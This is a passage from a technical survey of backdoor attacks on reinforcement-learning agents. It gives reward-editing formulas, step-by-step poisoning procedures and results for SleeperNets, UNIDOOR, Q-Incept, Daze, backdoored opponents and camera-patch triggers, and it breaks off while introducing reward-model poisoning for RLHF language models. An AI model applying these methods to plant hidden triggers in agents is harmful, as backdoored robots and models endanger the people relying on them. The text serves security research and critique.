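V′(δ(x)) = Σ π(a | δ(x)) × 1[a = a⁺] = π(a⁺ | δ(x))

The value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there, so the agent can raise that value only by taking the target action more often.

Suppose the target action leads to a wreck with a value of 5, the alternative leads to a clear road with a value of 50, and γ = 0.99. A fixed reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for the alternative gives totals of 5.95 and 48.5, so the agent still prefers the alternative. SleeperNets instead sets the rewards to −3.95 and −49.5, which makes the totals 1 and 0, so the agent prefers the target action.

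The correction on the step before a triggered state keeps the backdoor from affecting ordinary play. An agent that enters δ(x) gets r′ plus the discounted value of δ(x), which comes to

r − γV′(δ(x)) + γV′(x) + γV′(δ(x)) = r + γV′(x)

This is what the agent would have got by entering x with no trigger, so the extra state on the slow route no longer offers a bonus. The values of ordinary states therefore obey the same equations in the tampered task as in the original one. If D is the largest difference between the two sets of values, the equations imply D ≤ γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be zero. Rathbun and colleagues make the same argument using the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, and also cover tasks of fixed length. They conclude that a policy is optimal in the tampered task exactly when it always takes the target action in triggered states and acts optimally for the original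 task in all other states.

The proof rests on several assumptions. Triggered states must never occur naturally, because the false rewards would then conflict with the true ones. Each triggered state must correspond to exactly one ordinary state, which isn't quite true of a patch that covers part of the screen. The attacker must know the current policy's value in every state and be able to change rewards by any amount. The learner must also find an optimal policy. Rathbun and colleagues say that attacks can still succeed if triggered states are merely rare, and that the one-to-one condition is not a problem in practice. The assumption of unlimited reward changes matters more, because the guarantee no longer holds if the victim clips rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests attacks under such clipping.

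### Editing a finished episode

A real attacker does not know V′. SleeperNets estimates it from what happened later in the same episode, which is why the attack works in the outer loop:

1. The agent plays a whole episode of the untampered task with its current policy.
2. The attacker picks a random share β of the steps.
3. For each chosen step t, the attacker estimates the values of sₜ and sₜ₊₁ by adding up the discounted rewards that followed: V̂(sₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …
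4. The attacker adds the trigger to sₜ and replaces the reward with rₜ ← ±c − wγV̂(sₜ₊₁), where the sign is positive for the target action.
5. The attacker corrects the reward on the step before: rₜ₋₁ ← rₜ₋₁ − γrₜ + γV̂(sₜ).
6. The agent trains on the edited episode, and the cycle starts again with the updated policy.

The weight w (α in the paper) ranges from 0 to 1. When w is 1, the attacker subtracts the full estimated future reward from the reward at the triggered step, and when w is 0, the reward at that step is just ±c.

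The published pseudocode for step 5 doesn't match the theory. It subtracts only the discounted immediate reward of the triggered state, while the theory subtracts that state's discounted value. The difference is γ²V̂(sₜ₊₁), so the preceding step gets too high a reward when V̂(sₜ₊₁) is positive. At poisoning rates of 0.5% or less, this seems to have done little harm, judging by how well the poisoned agents played.

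The attacker has to recompute the false rewards as the policy improves. Suppose the attacker in the driving example had set the rewards only once, early in training, when the agent drove so badly that the clear road was worth only 20. The reward for the alternative action would be −19.8. Once the agent had learned to drive and the clear road was worth 50, the alternative would total −19.8 + 49.5 = 29.7, against 1 for the target action, and training would remove the backdoor. SleeperNets avoids this by recalculating the rewards from each new episode, which reflects the current policy's skill.

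A replay buffer could weaken the advantage of recalculating rewards. SleeperNets edits each episode once, before the agent stores it, so a deep Q-network would keep sampling false rewards the attacker computed for older policies. Rathbun and colleagues say the attack suits such learners, but their 2024 experiments used only PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates.

### Six tasks

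Rathbun and colleagues ran SleeperNets and BadRL on the same six tasks as the weak version of *TrojDRL*. The trigger was a 6-by-6 checkerboard in the four tasks with images. In Safety Car, it was a set of distance readings that showed four obstacles of a type that appears only once in the task. In the trading task, they gave the agent an extra input that was 1 when the trigger was present and 0 otherwise. The table averages three training runs.

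| Task | Maximum poisoning rate | Success, SleeperNets | Success, TrojDRL | Success, BadRL | Benign return, SleeperNets | Benign return, BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 83.6% |
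| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 100% |

Both rival attacks were weakened versions, and BadRL used these handmade triggers instead of its tuned one. Rathbun and colleagues argue that a common trigger makes it easier to compare the reward rules, and that anyone could add a tuned trigger to any of the attacks. That is reasonable, but the table therefore gives little evidence about BadRL at full strength. BadRL's 0.2% on Highway Merge is also weak evidence against fixed rewards, because few states in that task are damaging enough for BadRL to poison and it used only a small part of its allowance.

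SleeperNets was also tuned more than its rivals. The researchers reported its best result from three values of w and two of c in most tasks, and its rivals' best from two values of c. The extra tuning probably inflated its benign returns more than its success rates. On Safety Car, all six settings reached 100% success, but benign return ranged from 74% to 96.5%, with wide variation between runs.

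Subtracting future value was essential in only one of the six tasks, Car Racing. With c = 10, success there was 22% without the subtraction (w = 0), 74% at w = 0.5 and 100% at w = 1. In the other five tasks, some setting with w = 0 already reached 100%, and the headline result on Highway Merge used such a setting. On Highway Merge, the subtraction mainly let the attacker use a smaller reward. At c = 10, raising w from 0 to 1 in one set of runs increased success from 83.5% to 99.3%.

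At w = 0 SleeperNets gives the same ±c reward in triggered states as *TrojDRL* does, so its lead on Highway Merge must come from the two remaining differences, the correction on the preceding step and the use of finished episodes. Rathbun and colleagues credit the latter. One plausible reason is that an agent which encounters the trigger while driving can learn to avoid the target action there, and then never receives the bonus again. SleeperNets adds the trigger after the episode ends, to steps where the agent acted in ordinary states, so ordinary driving keeps supplying examples of the target action.

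On the same task, raising *TrojDRL*'s fixed reward c from 10 to 40 increased its success from 4% to 57% but lowered its benign return from 98% to 90%. At c = 50, success was still 57%. Increasing the poisoning rate to 2.5% with c = 40 raised *TrojDRL*'s success to 92%, though benign return dropped by 11%. SleeperNets reached 95% success at a rate of 0.25%. An appendix table appears to swap the two rivals' rows, so these figures follow the paper's text. At a poisoning rate of 5%, SleeperNets agents earned only 77% of a clean agent's return.

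The attacker can stop poisoning once the backdoor works reliably. All three attacks skipped a step or episode whenever the current success rate was 100%, but this lowered SleeperNets' poisoning rate the most because it usually reached 100% early. Its rate fell to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading. These rates count only triggered states, but SleeperNets also edits the reward on the step before each one, so the share of steps it alters can be nearly twice as high. To measure the success rate, the attacker has to run the current policy on triggered states, which requires more access than reading finished episodes.

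The conference version of the SleeperNets paper states more openly than the preprint that attacking an agent learning online requires direct control over the training process. The same editing could in principle work on a recorded dataset, where the attacker would only need to change the file, but Rathbun and colleagues did not test this.

Fixed rewards were still in use after 2024. In *TooBadRL*, published in 2025, the large reward can be the highest one seen before the attack began, and the attacker leaves the rewards for other actions unchanged.

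### Adjusting one reward during training

An attacker can adapt to the agent as it learns with less computation by keeping a single backdoor reward and adjusting its size during training. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first tested *TrojDRL*'s rule with different fixed rewards on 38 backdoors in six simple control tasks, and no single value worked on all of them. As the reward grew, the backdoor became more reliable and normal performance got worse. UNIDOOR uses these two trends to search for a good value while the agent trains.

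The attacker tracks the agent's normal performance and the backdoor's success rate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each new measurement counts for 1% of the running average, which smooths out fluctuations during training. The attacker also has an expected value for each number, which rises in a straight line to 0.97. The expected success rate reaches 0.97 halfway through training, and expected normal performance reaches it three quarters of the way through. If poisoning began near the start, then after 30% of training the attacker would expect a success rate of about 0.58 and normal performance of about 0.39.

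Poisoning starts after a short wait, by default until the agent has completed ten episodes or its performance has reached 0.05. The triggered state then pays +r for the target action and −r for any other. The search for r has two phases:

1. While the backdoor is still developing, the attacker raises r by a fixed amount whenever normal performance is above expectation and the backdoor is below it, or when the gap between the two is closing.
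2. Once the backdoor's success rate levels off, the attacker narrows the range of possible rewards. If normal performance is below expectation and falling, r becomes the new upper limit. If the success rate is below expectation and falling, r becomes the new lower limit. Either way, the attacker moves r to the middle of the new range.

For example, the range might start as 1 to 3, with r = 2. Two increases of 1 bring r to 4. If the agent's normal performance then falls, 4 becomes the upper limit and r drops to 2.5. If the backdoor weakens after that, 2.5 becomes the lower limit and r rises to 3.25.

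UNIDOOR adjusts to the learner using only two averages, and at any moment it gives the same reward in every triggered state. It therefore cannot solve a task that needs c to be above 65 in one state and below 2 in another. SleeperNets can, at least in theory, because it calculates a separate reward for each triggered step.

Ma and colleagues tested 53 backdoors on 11 tasks with three learning algorithms. They used only the reward rule from each rival attack, and they discuss SleeperNets but left it out of the comparison. The table shows some of the results for agents with a single backdoor. Each cell gives normal performance, then the attack's success rate.

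| Task | Fixed ±1 (TrojDRL's rule) | True reward plus 10 for the target action | UNIDOOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (pole balancing) | 0.991, 0.980 | 0.965, 0.996 | 0.999, 0.981 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.972, 0.883 | 0.508, 0.998 | 0.880, 0.891 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.658, 0.952 | 0.311, 0.949 | 0.844, 0.970 |
| Predator-prey (several agents, DDPG algorithm) | 1.000, 0.028 | 1.000, 0.205 | 0.939, 0.782 |
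| Average of all 13 comparisons | 0.908, 0.576 | 0.754, 0.736 | 0.939, 0.850 |

A reward of ±1 was about right for CartPole, damaging for Half Cheetah and far too small for the predator-prey game. UNIDOOR worked in all three and had the best combined score in 11 of the 13 comparisons, though the ±1 reward did better on Bipedal Walker. When the attacker planted several backdoors at once, UNIDOOR's average success rate fell to 0.677, barely above the 0.662 achieved with the extra 10 points, but its agents played much better without the trigger.

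Without the adjustments to r, UNIDOOR's success rate fell from 0.855 to 0.402 on the simple control tasks and from 0.888 to 0.011 on the simulated robots. The drop on the robots exaggerates the benefit of adjusting, since a fixed reward of ±1 succeeded at least 95% of the time on each of the three robots with a single backdoor. UNIDOOR's starting value was evidently much too low for these robots. The benefit of adjusting seems to be that the attacker doesn't have to guess the right reward beforehand.

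Forcing the target action at regular intervals also mattered on the robots, because an agent with continuous actions almost never picks the exact target by chance. Without forcing, success fell to 0.421. The initial wait made almost no difference on the simple tasks or the robots but helped a great deal in the multi-agent games. In *TooBadRL*, by contrast, poisoning from the start held the agent back. UNIDOOR's wait is much shorter, and its reward grows only if the agent is learning its task on schedule, which may give some of the same protection.

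The method also worked less well on agents that had finished training. When Ma and colleagues started from trained policies for the six simple tasks, they reached an average success rate of 0.745 with one backdoor, about 0.1 lower than when they poisoned training from the beginning. They suggest that a trained network is less able to learn something new.

UNIDOOR requires the attacker to show the trigger to the live agent to measure the success rate, so access to stored episodes is not enough. The attacker must also estimate the best and worst scores in the task and how long training will last, though errors of 20% in the best score or training length made little difference.

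### Looking for the smallest changes

Rathbun and colleagues say the main limitation of SleeperNets is that it may need enormous rewards, which a victim could notice as outliers. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead search for the smallest reward changes that produce the backdoor.

The trigger in this attack is a situation that can occur naturally but rarely does, such as a walking robot's head leaning back by more than 34 degrees, and the attacker alters no states during training. The attacker first trains a normal policy, then defines a target policy π† that copies it in ordinary states and takes a harmful action in triggered ones. The attacker then has to find false rewards that make π† the best policy.

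The attacker works backwards from a set of Q-values, as in the attacks on Q-tables. Many such sets make π† the best policy, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues look for the one that needs the least tampering. Let Q̄ be the attacker's chosen Q-values and Δ the change to each reward. The problem is to

minimise ½ Σ Δ(s, a)² + (ρ/2) Σ [ Q̄(s, a) + ε − Q̄(s, π†(s)) ]₊²

where Δ(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ E[ Q̄(s′, π†(s′)) ]

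The left-hand sum measures the tampering. The right-hand sum is a penalty, weighted by ρ, for every action that comes within ε of the target policy's action. This is a two-level problem because the rewards depend on Q̄, which the attacker is adjusting at the same time. The attacker represents Δ and Q̄ with separate networks and updates both by a small step after each batch of the victim's experience. Splitting the problem this way also avoids squaring an error that contains an average over next states, which would take two independent samples of the next state when the attacker sees only one.

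The search spreads the tampering over several steps because the penalty is the square of each reward change, so two changes of 1 carry half the penalty of one change of 2. Suppose that r = 1, γ = 0.9, and Q̄ is 12 at the current step and 10 at the next. The reward change is then 12 − 1 − 0.9 × 10 = 2. The attacker can shrink this change by lowering the current Q̄ or raising the next one. Raising the next one shifts part of the tampering to later steps.

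This attack follows the learner less closely than SleeperNets does. The attacker uses its own Q̄ and never reads the victim's values, although Zhang, Lu and colleagues describe the attack as reducing the false reward when the agent already values the target action enough. The victim's changing policy affects the attack only by determining which states and actions appear in the data.

They tested the attack on CartPole, the hopping robot and a two-legged walker, with five repeats. They also checked how an unpoisoned agent responds to the trigger, which most recent papers on backdoors don't do. The unpoisoned agent lost about 1% of its return on CartPole and the hopping robot and 5% on the walker, so the trigger alone does little harm.

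| Task | ε | Return lost with trigger | Return lost without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 | 85.0% | 6.7% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 82.3% | 2.2% |
| Walker | 0.25 | 71.3% | 4.6% |
| Walker | 0.5 | 84.9% | 25.6% |
| CartPole | 0.25 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| CartPole | 4.0 | 70.7% | 0.6% |

The paper's abstract reports results for the hopper at ε = 0.5 and the walker at ε = 0.25. No single value suits all three tasks, so an attacker who can't test the attack beforehand would have to guess.

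A separate test on CartPole compared the attack with three simpler reward rules, including one that pays the maximum reward for the target action and the minimum for anything else. All four worked. The poisoned agents scored between 490 and 497 out of 500 without the trigger and between 7 and 16 with it. In triggered states, the new attack changed rewards by 1.64 on the paper's scale, compared with 4.0 for the rule with the next smallest change. Averaged over all states, the figures were 1.58 and 1.75, a difference of only 10%, because the new attack makes much of its change in states without the trigger. A victim scanning for extreme rewards would notice less, but the attacker has to adjust the reward on every step of every batch, whereas SleeperNets edited at most about one step in a hundred in the main comparison.

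## Attacks with bounded rewards or limited access

SleeperNets may need arbitrarily large false rewards, which many victims' software would clip or rescale. Standard training code for Atari games, for example, clips rewards to a narrow range. On Q\*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and *TrojDRL* inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5, according to *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. This later paper, by the three researchers who designed SleeperNets, presents an attack whose false rewards stay within the range of the true ones.

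### Why a capped bonus fails

Their example is a task with two actions at the start. One action leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent collects 1 at every later step. The target action ends the episode with nothing. At γ = 0.9, the returns are

ordinary action: 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9

target action: 0

If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can at most give a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for the other action in the triggered start state. The target action is then worth 1 and the other action 9, so the agent ignores the trigger. At γ = 0.99, the other action is worth 99. SleeperNets would normally cancel the value of Prosper with a reward of −9, but a victim that clips rewards to this range turns the −9 into 0.

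Forcing the agent to take the target action, as *TrojDRL*'s strong attacker does, doesn't help either. The agent takes the action more often, but the action still ends the episode every time, so its value stays at 1.

### Editing what followed the action

An inception attack falsifies the action instead of relying on the reward. Suppose the agent took the ordinary action and prospered. After the episode, the attacker edits the record, adding the trigger to the start state and replacing the agent's action with the target action. The agent therefore learns from a record in which the target action led to Prosper. That action appears to be worth 10, the 9 from Prosper plus a bonus of 1, while the ordinary action is worth 9. At γ = 0.99, the values are 100 and 99. When the trained agent meets the trigger, it takes the target action and the episode ends.

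Gong and colleagues also replaced actions in recorded data, but they chose the steps at random, whereas the attacker here looks for steps where the agent's real action turned out well.

The researchers analyse an idealised version, in which the environment itself carries out the best available action whenever the agent picks the target action in a triggered state. They prove two theorems about this tampered task:

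- In every triggered state, the target action is the best one, whatever policy the agent currently follows.
- A policy is optimal in ordinary states of the tampered task exactly when it is optimal in the original task.

The first theorem suits a policy that is still learning because it covers both weak and expert policies. However, the attacker must know which action is best under the current policy at each moment. As with SleeperNets, triggered states must never occur naturally.

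The cap on rewards also weakens the first theorem slightly. To leave ordinary play undisturbed, the attacker has to subtract the discounted bonus from the preceding step's reward, which must also stay in range. If the preceding reward was r̂ and the lowest allowed reward is L, the bonus can be at most (r̂ − L)/γ. In the example, a preceding reward of 0 allows no bonus, and the two actions tie at 9. The published proof does not apply the cap here. With the cap applied, the argument proves only that the target action is never worse than the alternatives, not that it is always better.

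### How Q-Incept picks the steps

Q-Incept is the practical version of the attack. The attacker trains a separate deep Q-network on the agent's unedited experience and uses its estimates, Q̂, to score each recorded step:

F(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − average Q̂ under the agent's policy

The attacker approximates that policy from Q̂ as well, by assuming that the agent prefers actions with higher values. The attack then repeats five steps:

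1. The agent finishes an episode, and the attacker updates the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
2. The attacker scores every step and draws the permitted number at random, giving each a weight of e to the power |F|.
3. The attacker adds the trigger to the chosen states. Where F is positive, the attacker also replaces the recorded action with the target action.
4. The reward becomes the highest seen so far if the recorded action is now the target action, and the lowest otherwise. The attacker adjusts the preceding reward to compensate, within the same limits.
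5. The agent trains on the edited episode, and the attacker continues to train Q̂.

Suppose three steps score 4, −4 and 0.2. Their weights are 54.6, 54.6 and 1.2, so on the attacker's first draw, each of the first two has a 49% chance of being picked and the third has a 1% chance. The step that scored 4 teaches the agent that the target action leads to a good outcome under the trigger. The step that scored −4 keeps its real action and teaches the agent that taking a different action under the trigger leads to a bad outcome. In most tasks, the attacker replaced the action in about half of the poisoned steps. On CAGE-2, a simulation of defending a computer network, that share rose to about 87% by the end of training.

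The attacker has to keep updating Q̂ as the agent learns. It did so once every 50 time steps on the Atari games and once every two on Highway Merge, where training lasts only 100,000 steps. Q-Incept began poisoning after 4% to 10% of training, because an attacker using an untrained Q̂ would pick steps more or less at random. TooBadRL also delays its attack, but to give the victim time to learn.

On Highway Merge, the attacker's network seems to have learned too slowly. When the researchers replaced it with one they had fully trained beforehand, success rose from 62% to 93%.

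As with SleeperNets, poisoned steps can become outdated in a replay buffer. To avoid this when attacking a deep Q-network on Q\*bert, the researchers poisoned steps after the agent had drawn them from the buffer, just before it trained on them. The attack succeeded 92.6% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with no loss of benign return. They did not report results for poisoning each step only once, so it is unknown how much outdated steps would weaken the attack.

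### Results with capped rewards

The main tests used PPO agents on seven tasks, with five training runs each. All three attacks had to keep their false rewards within the range of true rewards observed so far.

| Task | Poisoning rate | Success, Q-Incept | Success, SleeperNets | Success, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
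| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The attacks get nearly the same results on Breakout, probably because a player can stand still for several steps without consequence. In Frogger, a wrong move can lose the game at once, so the target action is much harder to teach. Highway Merge allows only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish an agent that ignores the trigger. A crash also ends the episode.

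The attack is less reliable at lower poisoning rates. At roughly a third to a half of these rates, or three quarters on Highway Merge, it still succeeded 100% of the time on Q\*bert, Breakout and Safety Car, but its success rate dropped to 60% on Pacman and 31% on CAGE-2. The Pacman figure has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, so the backdoor evidently worked in some training runs and not in others.

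To isolate the effect of replacing actions in CAGE-2, the researchers kept Q-Incept's choice of steps and its false rewards but left the recorded actions unchanged. The attack's success rate fell from 93% to below 5%.

SleeperNets performed poorly partly because the researchers set it up to subtract the full estimated future reward, which works badly when rewards are bounded. With γ = 0.9 and an estimated future reward of 9, the false rewards would be 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 for the target action and 0 − 8.1 = −8.1 for any other. A lower bound of 0 raises both to 0, so the false reward no longer favours the target action. TrojDRL is the fairer comparison because its fixed rewards used the whole permitted range, and it still failed on most tasks.

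Q-Incept's rewards look ordinary, but it requires as much access as before. The attacker has to read and rewrite the states, actions and rewards in the victim's stored episodes, and train a second network alongside the victim's. On Q\*bert, training ran about 30% slower under Q-Incept than under SleeperNets, a slowdown the victim might notice.

### A simulator that never touches rewards

In 2026, Rathbun and colleagues described Daze, an attack that requires no access to rewards. The attacker publishes a simulator that returns only states. Because the attacker doesn't know the victim's task, Daze relies on the fact that acting at random works badly in almost every task.

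With probability β, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. What happens next depends on the agent's reply:

- If the agent's action is close enough to the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and does not advance the simulation. The agent then acts normally from there.
- If the action is too far from the target, the agent becomes "dazed". For several steps, the simulator carries out random actions in place of the agent's own, and marks the states it returns so that the agent can recognise the condition.

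The number of random actions is k times the largest difference in any component between the agent's action and the target, rounded up. With k = 8 and a target of −1 for every joint, an agent whose joint farthest from the target is at 0.5 gets 12 random actions (8 × 1.5), and one whose farthest joint is at −0.5 gets four. An agent with continuous actions can therefore approach the target gradually instead of having to find it by chance. In an Atari game, any wrong action triggers eight random ones.

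The victim's code computes every reward correctly. Rewards fall when the agent ignores the trigger because random actions really do make the robot stumble.

The incentive adjusts to the learner even though the attacker never reads the policy. An agent that obeys the trigger gets control back and continues with whatever skill it has at that stage. One that disobeys is made to act randomly, so it loses the difference between the return it would have earned and the return from random moves. Eight random moves might lower a beginner's return by one point, because it drives almost at random already, and an expert's by 30. The punishment is therefore weak early in training and grows as the agent improves. A fixed false reward has the opposite problem, since it matters less as the agent's ordinary returns rise.

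Rathbun and colleagues prove that every optimal policy in the tampered task takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that random behaviour is worse than the best policy in every state. This assumption probably fails in Breakout while the ball is far from the paddle. The researchers argue that the attack still works if the agent is likely to reach states where random actions do harm. The proof also assumes that the target action doesn't use up a time step, but in practice it does, while the simulation stands still.

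The table shows results for PPO agents with continuous actions and a trigger in 1% of states. The last column gives the extra share of steps that agents spent dazed.

| Task | Success, Daze | Success, SleeperNets | Benign return, Daze | Benign return, unpoisoned | Dazed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 | 0.3% |
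| Reacher | 98.5% | 0% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.2% |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 | 2.3% |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 | 1.7% |

SleeperNets could read and change rewards in these tests, but the researchers had to devise its continuous version themselves, as they did for *TrojDRL*. On Intersection, SleeperNets beat Daze on success but cut the average benign return to 159, which varied very widely between runs. In the first three tasks, the trigger and the dazed state were artificial flags added to the agent's input, which are easier to learn than anything in a camera image.

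Longer punishment worked better than more frequent triggers. On Hopper, with a trigger in 1% of states, the attack's success rate was 40% at a punishment length of k = 1, 70% at k = 4 and 96% at k = 16. At k = 4, doubling the trigger rate to 2% lowered the success rate from 70% to 55%.

Agents trained with TD3 were even more vulnerable, and the attack's success rate was 99.5% to 100% on the first three tasks. TD3 estimates an action's value partly from the value of the next state, and Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this is why it quickly learns to avoid actions that lead to a dazed state. Deep Q-networks were harder to attack on Breakout, where the success rate was 74% at a trigger rate of 0.3% and 90% at a trigger rate of 1%.

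On four Atari games, PPO agents took the target action in 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered states. Rathbun and colleagues also say that Daze preserved normal play much better than competing attacks did, but their comparison with Q-Incept seems to contain an error. The benign returns they list for Q-Incept at a poisoning rate of 0.3% exactly match those that the 2025 paper reported at 0.1% or less. At 0.3%, that paper reported a return of 583 for Pacman, close to Daze's 592, while Rathbun and colleagues list 457. Its Q\*bert return at that rate was higher than Daze's.

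They also moved the Intersection and Waiter policies from simulation onto physical robots with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. Without it, the Intersection robot waited for another robot to clear a crossing, and the Waiter robot carried a ball to a table on a plate. With the foam in view, the Intersection robot drove into the other robot, and the Waiter robot turned sharply left, dropped the ball and hit a wall. These demonstrations show that the backdoor can still work on hardware, but they don't show how often it does. The success rates in the table come from simulation, and the published speed measurements cover only two runs on each task.

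### Opponents that lose on purpose

Many agents learn by playing against other agents, and developers often download ready-made opponents. *BACKDOORL* (2021), an early backdoor attack in this setting, used an opponent's moves as the trigger, but the attacker also had to train the victim. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The attacker supplies only the opponent, which makes legal moves and sees what any opponent would see. The attacker cannot read or change the victim's observations, rewards or parameters.

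The trigger is four consecutive steps in which the opponent does nothing. In most of the tests, the attacker wants the victim to respond by doing nothing for four steps as well. Whenever the victim does so during training, the opponent starts to lose deliberately, and the victim scores real points. The attacker builds the opponent from three parts:

- a normal policy, the best of ten that the attacker trained against each other
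- a detector, which works out the victim's last action from changes on the screen and is right more than 99.5% of the time
- a losing policy, which gives points away as quickly as possible

The attacker freezes all three before the victim's training begins. The losing policy therefore has to reward a beginner as well as an expert, neither of which the attacker has seen. Liu and colleagues train it on the problem

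maximise, over losing policies, the minimum over opponents of E[the opponent's return]

The losing policy practices against opponents that try to score as little as possible, and it learns to give them points anyway. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's glove, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall. It stops giving away points once its losses pass a set limit, so the victim's reward for obeying stays about the same size as the victim improves.

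During training, the opponent started the trigger with 3% probability. The table shows how often victims responded to the trigger in testing. The LSTMs retain information from earlier play, while the CNNs take only the last ten frames as input.

| Game | PPO, LSTM | PPO, CNN | DQN, LSTM | DQN, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 91.3% | 35.0% | 86.5% | 33.8% |
| Surround | 83.2% | 67.3% | 84.4% | 53.4% |
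| Pong | 48.0% | 34.4% | 39.0% | 31.4% |

The headline success rate of over 90% comes from one combination out of twelve. Liu and colleagues think memory helps because the points arrive some time after the victim obeys. *BACKDOORL*, with full control of training, reached 93.6% on the same combination.

The damage grows with the share of steps the opponent spends on the trigger. In Boxing, the PPO victim with memory scored 82.6 without triggers, 67.9 when triggers took up 10% of the steps and 13.1 at 30%. Triggers at these levels did not lower the score of an unpoisoned Pong agent, so the trigger does no harm without the backdoor.

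Liu and colleagues describe the attack as almost invisible during training, but their figures only partly support this. For the Pong victim without memory, normal performance in testing fell from 18.9 to 15.3 at a trigger probability of 3% and to 12.2 at 5%, perhaps because practice against an opponent that sometimes gives up teaches less. In Surround, training episodes became 48% longer even at a trigger probability of 1%.

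In one failed variation, Liu and colleagues trained a network to choose when the opponent should show the trigger, rewarding the network when the victim responded. The attack's success rate generally exceeded 80% during training but was only 12% to 26% when they tested the finished Pong agents, worse than with random timing. The network had learned to show the trigger when the victim was already willing to do nothing. The attack therefore taught the victim little, because it exploited existing behavior, as a trigger tuned on a frozen policy does.

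The method also works when the attacker supplies a teammate, which plays badly whenever the victim ignores the trigger. In a four-player version of Pong, the success rate was 42% at a trigger probability of 3%. The backdoor fades slowly once the victim stops training against the opponent supplied by the attacker. In Surround, the success rate fell from 83% to 70% after 128,000 further steps against normal players.

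A careful developer might still find it odd that the downloaded opponent includes program code as well as an ordinary neural network. The opponent needs this code to keep track of its own score and switch between behaviours.

### Controlling the camera but not the laser scanner

An attacker can leave a printed patch on the floor where a robot's camera will see it, but cannot easily control the robot's other sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* studies this problem on a TurtleBot3, a small robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The policy receives the same patch with different scanner readings each time, which the researchers argue makes a fixed pattern unreliable.

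The DGBA attack trains the policy to respond to a family of patches. A diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing random noise, generates a new patch for each poisoned camera image. The patch covers 16 by 16 pixels of an 84-by-84 image. The attacker also varies the patch's size, brightness and contrast and sometimes hides part of it, to imitate what a real camera might capture.

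The attacker starts with a policy that can already navigate, then repeats this cycle 200 times:

1. Let the robot drive in simulation for 2,048 steps, and update the policy on this clean experience.
2. Pick the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and add patches to their camera images.
3. Train the policy directly to give the target command, such as "stop" or "turn right", on those images.
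4. Freeze the policy briefly, and adjust the patch generator so that its patches bring out the target command more strongly.

In step 4, the attacker searches on a frozen policy and repeats the search after every update, much as *TrojanTO* alternates between trigger and model. The advantages also come from the current policy, so the choice of steps changes with it. At the end, the attacker prints one patch from the generator.

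This procedure requires far more access than the paper's threat model allows. In the threat model, the attacker has limited control over the robot's sensors and can only add patches to a small part of the training data. To carry out the method, the attacker must also read the policy's advantages, train the policy on an extra loss and differentiate through it.

On the physical robot, the attacks had these success rates against two learning algorithms, PPO and the closely related TRPO:

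| Attack | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DGBA | 83.5% | 76.3% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 11.9% |

Without the patch, the robot with DGBA's backdoor reached its goal in 89.1% of trials under PPO, compared with 91.1% for an unpoisoned robot. Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 15% increased the attack's success to 89.4% but cut normal performance to 81.6%.

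DGBA may do better partly because it trains the policy directly on the target command, which is a stronger intervention than changing rewards. Tests that varied DGBA's own components are more informative. With PPO, its success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, to 51.6% when steps were chosen at random, and to 56.7% without the visual variations.

Varied patches clearly help, but these tests do not show that the laser scanner is the reason. Training on many patches should also make a policy more robust to changes in lighting and viewing angle, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment on a robot with only a camera. They also did not test the printed patch on an unpoisoned policy, so some of the 83.5% could be ordinary evasion.

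## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. Developers often score only the finished response, so researchers can treat the whole response as a single action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. An attacker who falsifies those preferences can corrupt the language model only by first corrupting the reward model.

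### Poison that passes through a reward model

The developer starts with a fixed set of comparisons. Each contains a prompt p, a response that somebody chose and one that they rejected. The reward model r learns by minimising

−log σ( r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected) )

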